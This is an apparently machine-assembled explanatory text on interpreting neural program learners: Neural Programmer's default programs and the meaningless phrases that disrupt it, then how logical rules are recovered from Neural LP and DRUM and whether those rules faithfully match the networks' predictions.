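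The network chose "max" at this step when given an empty question, though it applied it to the total medals column. It switched to "first" when given the actual question, which calls for a maximum.

The attributions could not explain why the network chose "prev" in the same program. The network also chose it for the empty question, and Mudrakarta and colleagues give no attribution to choices that are the same for the actual question and the empty one.

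### Programs chosen without a question

Mudrakarta and colleagues define a table's default program as the one the network chooses when the question is empty. Of the 320 tables in their published list, 109 had the default program "reset, reset, max, print" and 68 had "reset, prev, max, print". They used integrated gradients to trace these choices to column names. For the program with "prev", the influential names included "rank", "total", "gold", "silver" and "bronze".

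This suggests that the network learned the habit from medal tables in the training data, some of which probably had a total row that it needed to exclude. It chose "prev" based on the column names, not the entries below them, so it could not tell whether a particular table had such a row. The default for 10 tables, "reset, next, first, print", also looks odd given the operation definitions, because it drops the top row and then returns the second.

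When the network received real questions, 36.9% of the operations it chose matched those in the default program. Mudrakarta and colleagues take this as a sign that the network relied heavily on the table. But the figure is hard to interpret, because every default program on their list begins with "reset" and almost all end with "print". Many ordinary programs do the same, so there would be some overlap even if the table had no influence.

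In another test of how much of the question the network needed, Mudrakarta and colleagues ranked words by how often they received the highest attribution and deleted all but the top-ranked ones. With only "many", "number", "after", "total" and a marker for matches between question and table, the network kept more than half of its accuracy, though it still had the column scores, which depend on the original question.

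### Changing the table

If the network takes the top row because tables are usually sorted, its accuracy should fall when the contents of the table change. Mudrakarta and colleagues tested this on altered tables from *Inferring Logical Forms From Denotations* (Pasupat and Liang, 2016). Accuracy fell from 33.5% on the original validation set to 23% on the altered tables.

Pasupat and Liang had made these tables to detect what they call spurious programs, which give the right answer for the wrong reason. One example asks of a table of a runner's results, "Where did the last 1st place finish occur?" The answer is Thailand, but a program that picks the first-place finish with the longest time also returns Thailand, because that race happened to be a relay. In one altered table, the correct program returns China and the spurious one returns Germany.

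Such coincidences are very common. In the query language of Pasupat and Liang, which is more expressive than Neural Programmer's, an average of about 25,000 programs per question gave the right answer, including many ways of writing a correct program. Training only on answers does not directly favor the correct programs. *It was the training data pruning too!* (Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues, 2018) reports that a later table parser's accuracy fell from 43.3% to 36.3% without the step that filters out spurious programs.

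Mudrakarta and colleagues describe their test on Neural Programmer as an attack based on reordering rows, but Pasupat and Liang redrew the entries of each column separately, which breaks up the original rows, and kept sorted columns sorted. A medal table sorted by gold may therefore have stayed sorted, in which case "first" would still find the nation with the most gold. So the drop of 10.5 points shows that many programs depended on accidental features of the original tables, but it does not isolate the effect of row order. The test may also miss some of the shortcuts that prompted it.

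Dong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Power of Order*, ran a cleaner test on language models. They shuffled whole rows and columns, which leaves the information in a table unchanged, and removed questions that depend on the order, such as those about the first row. On WikiTableQuestions, the score of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the best open model they tested, fell from 0.47 to 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 1. An optimiser that searched for the most harmful order lowered it to 0.26. Reversing only the rows lowered it less, to 0.42, and column order generally mattered more than row order. These models are therefore sensitive to layout, as Neural Programmer was, but they don't produce a list of operations that would show where a shortcut entered.

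### Adding words that mean nothing

Mudrakarta and colleagues also used integrated gradients to list words that tended to trigger each operation. Some made sense, such as "least" for "min" and "most" for "max". Others did not, such as "not" for "next", "last" and "min"; "same" for "next" and "most frequent entry"; and "many" for "prev".

If these attributions were right, irrelevant phrases containing such words should disrupt the program. Mudrakarta and colleagues added several to the beginning or end of every question:

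| Added phrase | Accuracy, at the beginning | Accuracy, at the end |
|---|---|---|
| none | 33.5% | 33.5% |
| in not many words | 15.6% | 11.2% |
| in not a lot of words | 20.6% | 10.0% |
| if its all the same | 21.8% | 18.7% |
| one way or another | 23.5% | 20.0% |
| please answer | 32.3% | 30.7% |
| do you know | 31.2% | 29.5% |

The first four phrases together lowered accuracy to 3.3%. This appears to be the share of questions that the network still answered correctly under every one of the four, since no single phrase took accuracy below 10%. The last two phrases are controls made of words with low attribution, and together they lowered accuracy only to 27.1%.

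Removing words could also cause errors. In the question "what ethnicity is at the top?", the word "at" triggered the operation "next". Without it, the network chose a different operation and gave a wrong answer. Deleting such minor words from all questions reduced accuracy from 33.5% to 28.5%.

The contrast between the trigger phrases and the controls is good evidence that the attributions had identified real causes of the network's choices. Under hard selection, the printed program exactly describes how the network got from the table to its answer, even when someone has added "in not many words" to the question. But the program doesn't show why the network chose an operation, which may have been because of the word "not" or because medal tables often have a total row.

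## Neural LP: logical rules recovered from attention and memory weights

Yang and colleagues published Neural LP (Neural Logic Programming) in 2017. Unlike Neural Programmer, it keeps every option at test time, so its weights describe many short procedures at once. The weights can be read as a list of logical rules, each with a confidence.

Neural LP fills gaps in a knowledge base, which is a collection of facts such as "Uber has an office in New York" and "New York is in the USA". These two facts imply that Uber has an office in the USA, even if the knowledge base doesn't list it. The rule behind this inference is

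HasOfficeInCountry(Y, X) ← CityInCountry(Y, Z) ∧ HasOfficeInCity(Z, X)

The arrow means "follows from" and ∧ means "and". X is the entity in question (Uber), Y is the answer (the USA), and Z is the city that connects them. Many useful rules have exceptions. *Neurosymbolic Methods for Rule Mining* (Ławrynowicz, Galárraga and colleagues, 2024) gives the example that people speak the official language of the country where they were born, which can fail for people who grew up elsewhere. Neural LP therefore learns a confidence between 0 and 1 for each rule, which it uses to rank the possible answers.

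### Following a chain of facts by multiplying matrices

Neural LP stores each relation as a matrix with one row and one column per entity. The entry in row i and column j is 1 if the knowledge base contains the fact R(i, j), and 0 otherwise. An entity is a vector with a 1 in its own position and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying a relation's matrix M by a vector v gives

entry i of Mv = Σ M(i, j) × v(j), summed over all entities j

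Each entity i thus collects the values of all entities j that the relation links it to. Suppose Uber has offices in New York, Chicago and Paris. Multiplying Uber's vector by the matrix for HasOfficeInCity gives these cities, and multiplying the result by the matrix for CityInCountry gives their countries.

| Entity | Start | After HasOfficeInCity | After CityInCountry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber | 1 | 0 | 0 |
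| New York | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Chicago | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Paris | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| USA | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| France | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The USA gets a 2 because two chains of facts lead to it. *DRUM* (Sadeghian, Armandpour and colleagues, 2019), which presents a later system built on the same idea, states that, in general, the product of the matrices counts the paths from one entity to another that follow the given relations in order. Yang and colleagues describe an answer's score as the sum of the confidences of the rules that imply it, but their formulas add a rule's confidence once for every path that follows the rule to that answer.

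### Operator attention and memory attention

Neural LP learns one weight per relation at each step and computes a rule's confidence by multiplying the weights of its relations. FB15KSelected, one of the datasets in the experiments, has 237 relations, or 474 once Yang and colleagues add the inverse of each, so two-step rules require 948 weights. Learning a separate confidence for each of the 474² = 224,676 possible two-step rules would be impractical.

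With these weights alone, every rule would have the same length. Neural LP therefore stores the result of each step in a memory, and a second set of weights determines which earlier results a step starts from. Let x be the vector of the entity in question, M(k) the matrix of relation k, and T the maximum number of steps. The stored results u are

u(0) = x

u(t) = Σ a(t, k) × M(k) × [Σ b(t, s) × u(s)], for t = 1 to T

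u(T+1) = Σ b(T+1, s) × u(s)

The weights a(t, k) are the operator attention, which selects the relation. The weights b(t, s) are the memory attention, which selects among the results of earlier steps, including the starting entity at s = 0. At each step, the network averages the earlier results using the memory attention, then applies a weighted mixture of all relations to that average. The last line averages everything in memory, including the starting entity, without applying a relation. The weights in this average determine how much rules of each length contribute. The final score of an answer is its entry in u(T+1).

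A recurrent network, the controller, computes both sets of weights from the relation in the query, such as HasOfficeInCountry. It never receives the entity or the facts, which enter the calculation only through x and the matrices. For a given relation, the weights are therefore the same whether the query is about Uber or any other company, whereas a translation decoder produces a new grid of weights for every sentence.

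Yang and colleagues train the system on pairs of entities for which the query relation holds, maximising the logarithm of the correct answer's score. The training data contain no rules.

### The recovery algorithm, line by line

Because the whole calculation consists of sums and products, multiplying it out gives a weighted sum of rules. The algorithm of Yang and colleagues does this without using the matrices. It keeps lists of partial rules, each with a confidence and a sequence of relations:

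1. Store one partial rule for step 0, with an empty sequence and confidence 1. It stands for the starting entity.
2. At step t, take every partial rule stored at each earlier step s, and multiply its confidence by b(t, s).
3. Make one copy of each of these partial rules for every relation k. Multiply the copy's confidence by a(t, k), add k to the end of its sequence, and store it under step t.
4. Repeat lines 2 and 3 for every step up to T.
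5. For the final average, carry out line 2 once more with the weights b(T+1, s), skip line 3, and return the list.

For example, a network with two steps and two relations, A and B, might have operator weights a1 = (0.9, 0.1) and a2 = (0.1, 0.9), with A listed first. Step 1 can only start from the given entity. Step 2 has memory weights b2 = (0.2, 0.8), so it takes 0.2 from the given entity and 0.8 from the result of step 1. The final average weights the given entity, the result of step 1 and the result of step 2 by b3 = (0, 0.1, 0.9).

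Step 1 produces "A" with confidence 0.9 and "B" with confidence 0.1. At step 2, the memory weights scale these to 0.72 and 0.08 and give the empty rule 0.2. The algorithm then extends each of the three rules with both A (weight 0.1) and B (weight 0.9). The final average weights the list from step 1 by 0.1 and the list from step 2 by 0.9.

| Rule | Stored at step 1 | Stored at step 2 | Final confidence |
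|---|---|---|---|
| A then B | – | 0.648 | 0.583 |
| B alone | 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.172 |
| A alone | 0.9 | 0.02 | 0.108 |
| A then A | – | 0.072 | 0.065 |
| B then B | – | 0.072 | 0.065 |
| B then A | – | 0.008 | 0.007 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Multiplying the operator weights alone gives "A then B" a weight of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The memory weights reduce this to 0.583 because some of the weight skips step 1 or stops before step 2. Skipping step 1 accounts for 0.162 of the 0.172 assigned to "B alone". The published algorithm does not merge duplicates, so "A alone" appears on its list twice, with weights of 0.09 and 0.018, and the reader has to add them.

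The list also grows quickly, with (R + 1)^T entries before merging for R relations and T steps, or about 43 million when both are eight. Confidences can only fall as the algorithm proceeds, so partial rules with low confidence could be dropped early, but this might discard many small duplicates that together add up to a rule that matters.

### How much a step is used

Neural Programmer fills up short programs with "reset", whereas Neural LP can leave a step out by giving its result little memory weight. The following measure of how much a step is used is a derivation from the update rule, and Yang and colleagues do not report it. Define the use of a step as the share of the total rule weight that passes through it. Since the final average receives all the weight, its use is 1. The use of every earlier step follows by working backwards:

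use(t) = Σ b(s, t) × use(s), summed over all later steps s, including the final average

In the example, step 2 has a use of 0.9. Step 1 passes 0.1 directly to the final average and 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 through step 2, so its use is 0.82. A reader who looked only at the final average might dismiss step 1 because its weight there is 0.1. The operator weights don't appear in the formula because they sum to 1 at every step, so they divide the weight among relations without changing the total.

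Two sums check the arithmetic. The starting entity's use must total 1, and it does, with 0 directly, 0.18 through step 2 and 0.82 through step 1. The uses of steps 1 and 2 must add up to the average rule length. They add up to 1.72, which matches the table, where one-step rules have 0.28 of the weight and two-step rules have 0.72.

A step is unused if every later step, including the final average, either gives its result a memory weight of zero or is itself unused. This is the soft counterpart of the backward check for Neural Programmer. Softmax weights are never exactly zero, so the 0 in b3 must be rounded, and an observer would have to choose a threshold below which a weight counts as zero. The controller still has to run through an unused step, as Neural Programmer's history network does.

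A step with low use can still be important, because scores also depend on the number of paths. Suppose "A then B" reaches an answer by one path and "A then A" reaches it by ten. "A then A" could then contribute 0.65 to the score and "A then B" 0.58, even though "A then B" has nine times the confidence. Yang and colleagues also mention that scaling each stored vector to unit length sometimes helps training. If this is done, a rule's contribution also depends on the scaling, which varies between entities and which the recovery algorithm does not account for.

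A step can also have high use and still have no effect on the answers. If relation A linked every entity only to itself, "A then B" would give the same answers as "B" alone, and step 1 would have almost no effect despite its use of 0.82. Sadeghian and colleagues deliberately add such a relation to their system so that rules can be shorter than the number of steps. In that design, the operator weights show which steps are idle.

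Yang and colleagues compared models with two and three steps. On a biomedical dataset, the right answer was among the top ten for 92.0% of queries with two steps and 93.2% with three. On a dataset of kinship terms, the figures were 90.2% and 90.1%. The third step evidently made little difference to these results, but without the memory weights we can't tell whether the networks bypassed it or used it without benefit.

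### Rules for where people marry

For the relation marriage_location, which links a person to the place where they married, Yang and colleagues print three recovered rules:

| Rule | Confidence | In words |
|---|---|---|
| marriage_location(C, A) ← nationality(C, B) ∧ contains(B, A) | 1.00 | C married somewhere in C's own country |
| marriage_location(B, A) ← nationality(B, A) | 0.35 | the place of marriage is B's country itself |
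| marriage_location(C, A) ← place_lived(C, B) ∧ contains(B, A) | 0.24 | C married within a place where C has lived |

The first rule has a confidence of 1.00 because Yang and colleagues divide all confidences by the largest one for the relation, not because the rule is certain. The same division would turn the 0.583, 0.172 and 0.108 of the worked example into 1.00, 0.30 and 0.19. The divided values don't show how much of the total weight the printed rules have. If the printed rules were the only ones, the first would have 63% of the weight, but it could have far less.

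The rules are sensible clues but weak predictors. Every town in a country satisfies the first rule, so it can't identify the right town.

The printed confidences reveal something about the operator weights too. The first and third rules both apply "contains" at step 1 and differ only at step 2, so "place_lived" must have 0.24 times the operator weight of "nationality" there. The same reasoning can predict the confidence of a rule that the paper does not print. For partially_contains(C, A), which links regions that overlap, the three printed rules are:

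- 1.00: A and C both lie in some region B.
- 0.45: A contains B, which contains C.
- 0.35: C contains B, which contains A.

Compared with the first rule, the second reverses the relation at step 1 and the third reverses it at step 2. Reversing both gives the rule that A and C both contain some region B, and its confidence has to be 0.45 × 0.35 = 0.16. That rule comes closest to what overlap means, but the network could not raise its confidence without changing the confidence of other rules. Shared weights can also give spurious rules a high confidence.

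### Longer rules and a grid of directions

Most of these benchmarks need only short rules. To test longer ones, Yang and colleagues built a knowledge base of neighbouring cells in a 16-by-16 grid. Each query is a random series of directions, such as North_SouthWest. The network receives only the query's name and pairs of start and end cells, and must learn which sequence of moves leads from one to the other. Neural LP learned rules of length 6 to 8 accurately, and it handled long paths better than an earlier method that alternated between proposing rules and adjusting their weights.

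The measure of success, however, was the end cell, which many routes can reach. Going north and then south-west leads to the same cell as going south-west and then north, or as moving west once, as long as the path stays within the grid. A correct answer therefore does not show that the network recovered the sequence in the query. The network also does not need to concentrate its weight on one rule, because all these routes add to the score of the same cell.

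### Entities absent from training

Many competing methods learn a vector for every entity, so they have no useful vector for an entity that was not in the training examples. Yang and colleagues tested this by removing every training example that shared an entity with a test query. The table compares Neural LP with TransE, which uses entity vectors. WN18 comes from WordNet, a dictionary database, and the other two datasets come from Freebase, a database of general facts.

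| Right answer in the top ten (%) | WN18 | FB15K | FB15KSelected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural LP, ordinary test | 94.5 | 83.7 | 36.2 |
| Neural LP, unseen entities | 94.5 | 73.3 | 28.0 |
| TransE, ordinary test | 90.9 | 53.9 | not given |
| TransE, unseen entities | 0.01 | 0.48 | 0.53 |

This follows from the design, since nothing Neural LP learns refers to a particular entity. The knowledge base must still contain facts about the new entities, because otherwise the matrices hold no links for them. The declines on the two Freebase datasets may simply reflect the smaller training sets.

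The level of some of these figures is less certain. *RNNLogic* (2020) points out that many methods rank the right answer just below the entities with higher scores, even if it is tied with thousands of others. This matters for rule learners because every entity that no rule reaches scores zero. If the rules reach only three of 40,943 entities, all wrong, the right answer ranks fourth under this convention. Its average rank over random orderings of the tied entities would be about 20,000.

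When *RNNLogic* reran Neural LP with this fairer treatment, the top-ten figure for FB15KSelected was 36.1%, almost the same as before. For WN18RR, a harder version of WN18, it was 40.8%, compared with the 56.6% that Sadeghian and colleagues list for Neural LP. The rerun did not include WN18, so Neural LP's 94.5% on that dataset may also be too high.

### Recovered rules against known ones

Real knowledge bases do not come with a list of correct rules, so Cornelio and Thost (2019), in *RuDaS*, generated artificial knowledge bases from known rules, then removed some facts and added irrelevant ones. They kept the rules that Neural LP recovered with sufficient confidence, applied them to fresh facts, and compared the results with those of the true rules. On average over 120 datasets, 17% of the facts the recovered rules produced were correct, and the rules produced 24% of the facts they should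 have. The figures for AMIE+, a program that searches for rules directly, were 30% and 73%.

These results measure whether the rules are true, not whether they describe the network. A wrong rule is still a faithful description of a network that has learned it. Part of the shortfall probably also comes from the kinds of rule that Neural LP can express. It is limited to chains, in which each relation leads from one entity to the next (Johnson, Kerce and Fekri, 2025, *GLIDR*). The chapter by Ławrynowicz and colleagues contains a simple rule that does not fit this form: a person speaks the official language of a country if they were born there and are also a citizen of it. A chain can use either condition, but it can't require both to hold for the same country.

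GLIDR allows such branches and loops, but it has to test each possible answer separately, while Neural LP scores all of them in one pass. Ranking the answers for FB15KSelected took Johnson and colleagues about 40 hours on four high-end graphics processors. The right answer was in the top ten for 35.6% of queries, no better than with Neural LP.

The system in *ANDRE* (Sharifi, Wei and Fallah, 2026) does not use a sequence of steps. It gives each candidate condition three weights, for including it in a rule, negating it or leaving it out, so the third weight directly indicates how little the condition is used. In the paper's comparison, the system found fully accurate rules for all ten classic rule-learning tasks, while Neural LP did so for three, including "grandparent", a chain of two parent relations.

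## Whether the recovered rules match the model's predictions

Neural LP's recovery algorithm multiplies out the network's whole calculation, so the full list of rules, with the confidence and number of paths for each, reproduces the network's scores exactly unless the network also rescales its vectors. But the list can have millions of entries, so readers look at the rules near the top and treat them as ordinary if-then rules. Sadeghian and colleagues showed in 2019 that false rules can rank near the top only because they share weights with true ones. Tena Cucala, Cuenca Grau and Motik (2022), in *Faithful Approaches to Rule Learning*, proved that for some Neural LP networks, no set of ordinary if-then rules makes the same predictions.

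### How two true rules create two false ones

Suppose the training data support two rules equally, "A then B" and "C then D". Neural LP has one weight per relation at each step, so it has to split the weight of step 1 between A and C, and the weight of step 2 between B and D. Leaving the memory weights aside, a rule's confidence is the product of its two weights:

| | B (0.5) | D (0.5) |
|---|---|---|
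| A (0.5) | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| C (0.5) | 0.25 | 0.25 |

"A then D" and "C then B" get the same confidence as the two true rules, even if both are false. Changing the weights doesn't solve the problem. The confidences of the two false rules multiply to the same number as those of the two true rules, because both products contain the same four weights. So one of the false rules is always at least as strong as the weaker true one.

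A table has rank one if every entry is a row weight times a column weight. With three steps, the table becomes a three-dimensional array, or tensor, with the same restriction. Sadeghian and colleagues state the general result as a theorem. A chain of other rules connects any two rules of the maximum length. Each rule differs from the next in a single relation, and no rule in the chain has a lower confidence than the weaker of the two it connects.

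To prove this, we can replace the relations in each rule, one at a time, with the heaviest relation at that step. No replacement can lower the confidence, and both rules end up as the same top rule. If two three-step rules share no relation at any step, the chain between them contains at least two more rules. A network that should have learned only the first two has then also learned at least two false ones.

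On a dataset of family relations, Neural LP's top rule for "son", that a brother of A's son is also A's son, was correct. The second rule, that A's brother is A's son, was wrong. Sadeghian and colleagues attribute its high confidence to the weight on "brother", which it shares with the first rule. The theorem doesn't strictly cover this case, because the second rule is shorter, but the same sharing of weights is involved.

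### Several weight sequences and an explicit no-op

DRUM, the system of Sadeghian and colleagues, computes several sequences of weights for each relation and adds their results. One sequence can put all its weight on "A then B" and another on "C then D", so the two false rules get no weight. A second theorem shows that one sequence per rule is enough to represent any set of rules with any confidences.

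The theorem guarantees that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. DRUM used only three or four sequences in the experiments, so among five rules with no relations in common, some would still have to share a sequence. The extra sequences still helped. With rules of up to three steps, going from one sequence to four raised the proportion of queries with the right answer ranked first from 85% to 91% on the family dataset, from 63% to 66% on a biomedical dataset, and from 43% to 46% on a dataset of kinship terms.

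DRUM has no memory weights, so it allows shorter rules by using the identity relation, which links every entity only to itself. A step that puts all its weight on this relation changes nothing. The same rule can therefore appear in several forms. In a three-step model, the rule "A alone" can use A at step 1, 2 or 3 and the identity relation at the other two, and the network adds up the confidences of all three versions.

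To compare the quality of the rules, Sadeghian and colleagues asked two computer science students to go down each system's list and mark the first rule that seemed wrong. The students did not know which system had produced which list.

| Correct rules before the first error | Neural LP | DRUM |
|---|---|---|
| father | 2 | 5 |
| sister | 3 | 10 |
| uncle | 6 | 6 |

This small test measures whether the rules are true of families. Even if every rule recovered from a network is true, the network could still make many of its predictions for reasons the rules don't cover.

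### Soundness and completeness

Tena Cucala and colleagues compare the rules with the network itself. A set of rules is sound for a network if, on every possible dataset, the network predicts every fact that the rules derive. It is complete if the rules derive every fact that the network predicts. A set that is both sound and complete is faithful.

*Faithful Rule Extraction for Differentiable Rule Learning Models* (Wang, Tena Cucala and colleagues, 2024) illustrates soundness and completeness with a network that suggests diagnoses. Alice has a fever, which can indicate flu or tuberculosis, and has been in contact with Bob, who has flu. The network predicts that Alice has flu. The rule "patients have whatever their symptoms indicate" is unsound because it also derives tuberculosis, which the network did not predict. If the extracted rules don't derive flu, they are incomplete, and a doctor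 consulting them would find no explanation for the diagnosis.

Neural LP ranks possible answers by score. Tena Cucala and colleagues count a fact as predicted if its score exceeds a classification threshold. The recovery algorithm also uses a threshold and keeps only rules whose confidence exceeds it.

The extracted rules are sound whenever the extraction threshold is at least as high as the classification threshold. A fact's score is a sum with no negative terms, because softmax never produces negative weights. If a rule with a confidence of 0.8 derives a fact, that fact's score is therefore at least 0.8, whatever the other rules contribute. With both thresholds at 0.75, the network must predict every fact that this rule derives.

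This can fail with a lower extraction threshold. Suppose a rule's confidence and the classification threshold are both 0.5. A fact supported only by one match of this rule scores exactly 0.5, which does not exceed the classification threshold, so the network doesn't predict it. But an extraction threshold of 0.4 would keep the rule, and the rule would derive the fact. The guarantee also requires the original confidences. The ones Yang and colleagues printed for marriage_location are unsuitable because they were divided by the largest confidence, which can lift a rule above a threshold it did not reach before.

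### One path or two

Completeness is harder to achieve. Tena Cucala and colleagues proved this with a two-step network that has only one rule to apply. Under this rule, a "target" relation holds between two entities if a "link" relation connects the first to a third entity and the third to the second. The weight on "link" is 0.5 at step 1 and 1 at step 2. The memory weights pass each result straight to the next step, so the rule's confidence is 0.5, which is below the classification threshold of 0.75.

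The first dataset contains two facts, link(a, b) and link(b, d), which form one path from a to d. The second dataset adds link(a, c) and link(c, d), which form another. To decide whether target(a, d) holds, the network starts at d and works backwards:

| Entity | Start | One path, after step 1 | One path, after step 2 | Two paths, after step 1 | Two paths, after step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
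| a | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| b | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| c | 0 | – | – | 0.5 | 0 |
| d | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With one path, the score is 0.5 and the network predicts nothing. With two, the score is 1 and the network predicts target(a, d). In effect, the network predicts the target if there are at least two paths.

No rule set can reproduce the network if it is written in Datalog, a standard language of if-then rules for deriving new facts from a database. A Datalog program that did so would derive target(a, d) from the second dataset. Renaming c to b throughout that dataset merges the two paths and gives exactly the first dataset. Datalog rules can require two entities to be the same but not to be different, so every derivation still works after the renaming, provided the program doesn't mention c by name. We can always choose c so that it doesn't. The program would therefore also derive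 target(a, d) from the first dataset, where the network predicts nothing.

Changing the extraction threshold doesn't help. Above 0.5, the algorithm drops the only rule, which leaves the two-path prediction unexplained. Below 0.5, it keeps the rule, which then produces a false prediction in the one-path case.

Extracted rules also miss predictions for reasons other than path counting, which is the only one of these problems that Datalog cannot express. In the worked example for the recovery algorithm, "A then B" had a confidence of 0.583 and "B alone" had 0.172, so an answer that each rule reaches by one path scores 0.755. At a threshold of 0.7, the network predicts that answer although neither rule passes on its own. A Datalog rule could require both conditions to hold, but the recovery algorithm produces only single chains. The algorithm also lists "A alone" as two entries of 0.09 and 0.018.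 At a threshold of 0.1, it discards both, while the network adds them to get 0.108 and makes the prediction.

### How many predictions the rules explain

Trained networks could in principle avoid all these cases. To see whether they do, Tena Cucala and colleagues trained three-step Neural LP models on 12 benchmarks, four each from Freebase, WordNet and NELL (a collection of facts gathered from the web). They set the extraction threshold equal to the classification threshold, which gives the largest rule set their theorem guarantees to be sound. They then counted how many of each network's predictions the rules derived.

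On the Freebase and NELL benchmarks, the rules often derived less than 3% of the predicted facts. On WordNet, they typically derived 5–30%. The rules derived more of the predicted facts at lower thresholds. On one Freebase benchmark, they derived 4.2% at a threshold of 0.001 and 0.29% at 0.005. At a threshold of 0.5, they derived 0.0% on all 12 benchmarks.

The confidence of a three-step rule is low mostly because it is a product of seven weights, three for the relations and four for the memory. If each weight is 0.5, the product is about 0.008, and most of the weights in these models were smaller than 0.5. A fact can still reach a high score because many paths and many weak rules contribute to it. The few rules a reader sees may therefore all be sound but contribute little to most of the network's predictions.

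### Replacing sums with maxima

Tena Cucala and colleagues also redesigned the network so that extraction becomes exact. Their version, max-Neural-LP, replaces every sum in the calculation with a maximum, so its matrix multiplication keeps only the largest contribution from any path instead of adding them all up. It also takes the maximum when it combines relations and when it combines stored results.

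A fact's score is then the confidence of the strongest single rule that applies to it. In the counterexample, both paths still arrive at a with 0.5, but their maximum is also 0.5, so the second path makes no difference. With equal thresholds, the unchanged recovery algorithm now gives a faithful rule set, because any fact that scores above the threshold gets its score from a rule that is also above it and therefore on the list. Replacing only the sum over paths would not be enough, because several weak rules could still add up to a prediction.

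*Implementing Tensor Logic* (2026) removes counts in a related way. It multiplies matrices as usual and then applies a step function, which turns every positive number into 1. Repeatedly applying the rule for "ancestor" to 1,727 parent links gave all 33,945 ancestor relationships, as the corresponding Datalog program would.

The redesign seems to do little harm to the model's predictions. Tena Cucala and colleagues tested both versions on equal numbers of true and false facts. By F1 score, max-Neural-LP did at least as well as Neural LP on 11 of the 12 benchmarks. It scored 43.9% to Neural LP's 38.9% on one Freebase benchmark, and 60.7% to 12.3% on one NELL benchmark. But neither version's F1 score exceeded 17% on any WordNet benchmark. On two of those benchmarks, the redesign also lowered accuracy, from 48.4% to 26.8% and from 46.0% to 17.0%. Guessing would give 50%.

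A faithful rule set may still be too long to read. The best classification threshold for max-Neural-LP was typically around 0.00001, so an exact description has to include every rule with a confidence above that. With 200 relations there are 8 million possible three-step rules, and many of them could qualify.

### Exact rules for DRUM

Wang and colleagues extended the analysis to DRUM in 2024. DRUM also counts paths, so some DRUM models match no Datalog program. In their example, the network adds 1 to the score for "Alice has flu" for each flu patient she has been in contact with. The threshold is 1.5, so it predicts flu if there are at least two such patients. On their benchmarks, ordinary extracted rules derived less than 7% of DRUM's predictions.

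Their solution is to extend the rule language with inequalities. In the flu example, the rule requires that Alice has been in contact with two people, z1 and z2, who both have flu, and that z1 ≠ z2. The inequality blocks the renaming argument, because z1 and z2 can no longer stand for the same person. With such rules, Wang and colleagues can describe any DRUM model faithfully. They first work out how many paths a chain needs to produce a prediction by itself:

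paths needed = (threshold / weight of the chain, rounded down) + 1

A chain with a weight of 0.01 needs 51 paths to exceed a threshold of 0.5. Its rule has 51 copies of the chain and an inequality for each of the 1,275 pairs of copies. Different chains can also contribute to the same prediction, so the algorithm has to go through all combinations of path counts. Ten chains that each need up to 51 paths have 52 to the tenth power, or about 10^17, combinations. Wang and colleagues accept that this is often impractical and offer two ways to avoid this search.

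One approach is to extract rules for a particular dataset. For every fact the network predicts there, the algorithm counts the paths between the two entities and writes a rule that requires those paths, up to the number needed. The rules are sound for any data but complete only for that dataset. On all 13 benchmarks, with chains of up to two steps, extraction took less than three minutes. But Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the rules can have many conditions and may be hard to interpret.

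The other approach is to restrict the network. A variant called SMDRUM uses maxima within each weight sequence but still adds up the sequences. It can't count paths, but it can combine a few chains, and listing all the combinations still takes exponential time. MMDRUM uses maxima throughout, and its exact rules are single chains that the algorithm can extract in minutes. However, MMDRUM cannot learn the rule that a person is a citizen of a country if they were born there and live there. DRUM can, by giving each condition a weight of 0.5 and using a threshold of 0.75, so that neither condition is enough alone.

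The F1 scores below are for one benchmark of each kind:

| F1 score (%) | DRUM | SMDRUM | MMDRUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freebase (version 2) | 56.7 | 55.1 | 55.0 |
| NELL (version 1) | 85.4 | 81.4 | 31.9 |
| WordNet (version 2) | 75.6 | 68.5 | 61.8 |
| Family | 89.4 | 90.1 | 93.1 |

On the other three NELL benchmarks, the variants were within half a point of each other, so the collapse on version 1 is an exception. MMDRUM lost between 6 and 14 points on the four WordNet benchmarks, so DRUM evidently uses sums there, which a list of separate chains can't describe. On the family dataset, by contrast, MMDRUM did best. Wang and colleagues thought many of SMDRUM's more complex rules looked irrelevant, and they suspect overfitting.

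### Faithful extraction in 2025 and 2026

Some newer rule learners don't aim for exact extraction. GLIDR, the 2025 system that allows branches and loops, was partly a response to path counting, which Johnson and colleagues regard as an obstacle to extracting rules from Neural LP and DRUM. GLIDR combines conditions by taking their minimum and keeps its values between 0 and 1. But it still adds relations together when the choice between them is uncertain, and accuracy drops sharply when the extraction algorithm has to pick one. The share of queries with the right answer in first place fell from 93.2% to 68.4% on the family dataset, from 73.5% to 61.7% on kinship terms and from 87.8% to 71.2% on biomedical data.

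One extracted rule is an example of such blending. Under this rule, X is Y's niece if X is the niece of some Z, Y is X's aunt or uncle, and Y is Z's brother. The last condition requires Y to be a man, so the rule never applies to aunts, though someone reading it quickly might assume that it does.

Most recent work with formal guarantees concerns graph neural networks, which update each entity's vector from those of its neighbours instead of attending step by step. *Relational Graph Convolutional Networks Do Not Learn Sound Rules* (2024) reports that summing is a problem here too, with a trade-off between performance and rule extraction in networks that sum neighbours' vectors. Many other networks take the average, and Morris and Horrocks (2025), in *Sound Logical Explanations for Mean Aggregation Graph Neural Networks*, proved that this creates a harder problem than DRUM's. Such a network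 can learn to predict a property if at least half of an entity's neighbours have it. The required number then grows with the number of neighbours, which no formula of first-order logic can express, whereas inequalities can express a fixed threshold such as "at least two".

Morris and Horrocks therefore gave up on a complete rule set and looked for a sound rule behind each prediction, which they can always construct if the network has no negative weights. Requiring non-negative weights lowered accuracy from 97.1% to 91.5% on a dataset about universities, but raised it from 75.2% to 93.4% on a NELL benchmark. Some of the sound rules were absurd, such as one from the university data by which everything is a publication. Publications in that dataset have no incoming links, so the network had apparently learned to treat an absence of information as a sign that something is a publication.

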